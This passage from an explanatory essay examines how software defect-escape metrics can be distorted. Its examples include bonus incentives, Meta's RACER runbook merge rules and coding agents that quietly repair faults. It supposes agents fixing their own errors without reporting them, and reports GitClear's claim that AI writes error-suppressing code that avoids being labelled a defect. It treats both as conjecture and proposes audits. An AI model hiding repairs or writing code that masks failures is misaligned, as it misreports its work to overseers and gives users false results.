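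If a low escape count earns a bonus, developers have a reason to call a bug a feature request or fix it without reporting it. Records are incomplete even without this motive. Adams and colleagues note that engineers at Meta can fix a fault without filing an incident, and that some reverts are only precautions. Evidence of deliberate relabelling is much harder to find. Briand and colleagues warned in 1997 that inspectors required to find a minimum number of defects might stop once they reached it, but they offered no data. The idea that reviewers hide escapes to protect their records is plausible, but for now it is conjecture.

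Meta's rules could create a similar temptation. Its RACER agent works from sets of instructions called runbooks. Changes from a runbook can merge without human review only if the runbook has caused no incidents in the past 60 days, among other conditions. Someone who depends on that runbook would have a reason to classify the next incident as something else, though there is no evidence that anyone has. A team can check for this by having an outsider reclassify a random sample of bug reports and feature requests without knowing who reviewed the code.

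Agents may also repair their own faults without leaving a usable record. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also opened most of the fixes in their data. Those fixes were visible as pull requests, as are Pomona's improvements at Bloomberg, which are labelled as AI-written. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes plans for agents that would reduce the risk in existing code before it causes trouble, which could lead to many more repairs by agents.

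A repair is much harder to count if an agent makes it while working on something else and doesn't mention it in the commit description. If agents repaired half of the errors that reviewers missed before anyone else found them, and didn't report the repairs, the recorded escape rate could fall by half with no improvement in review. How often this happens is also conjecture. Teams can require agents to submit each repair separately and name the change that caused the fault, then check a sample of the agents' other commits for unreported repairs.

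Harding, GitClear's founder, makes a different claim, that AI tends to hide errors in the code it writes. He told LeadDev that AI tends to choose code that "won't be labeled as a defect". On the average-order page from the earlier example, an AI might write code that catches the division by zero and shows an average of 0. A crash would soon lead to a complaint, but a customer with no orders may never question the zero. If the same code also catches a failure to load the orders, regular customers will see a false average, and the fault could go unnoticed for months.

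His evidence is the 47% rise in error-hiding code mentioned earlier. GitClear measures how densely code contains patterns such as blocks that catch errors, operators that skip missing values, and placeholder functions that suppress signs of unexpected input. Good programmers also use the first two, for instance to keep a page working when an optional service is down. The increase therefore supports the claim that code now suppresses more errors, but GitClear hasn't shown that more faults go undiscovered as a result. A team can test this on its own code by making a database or service fail and checking whether the program reports the problem.
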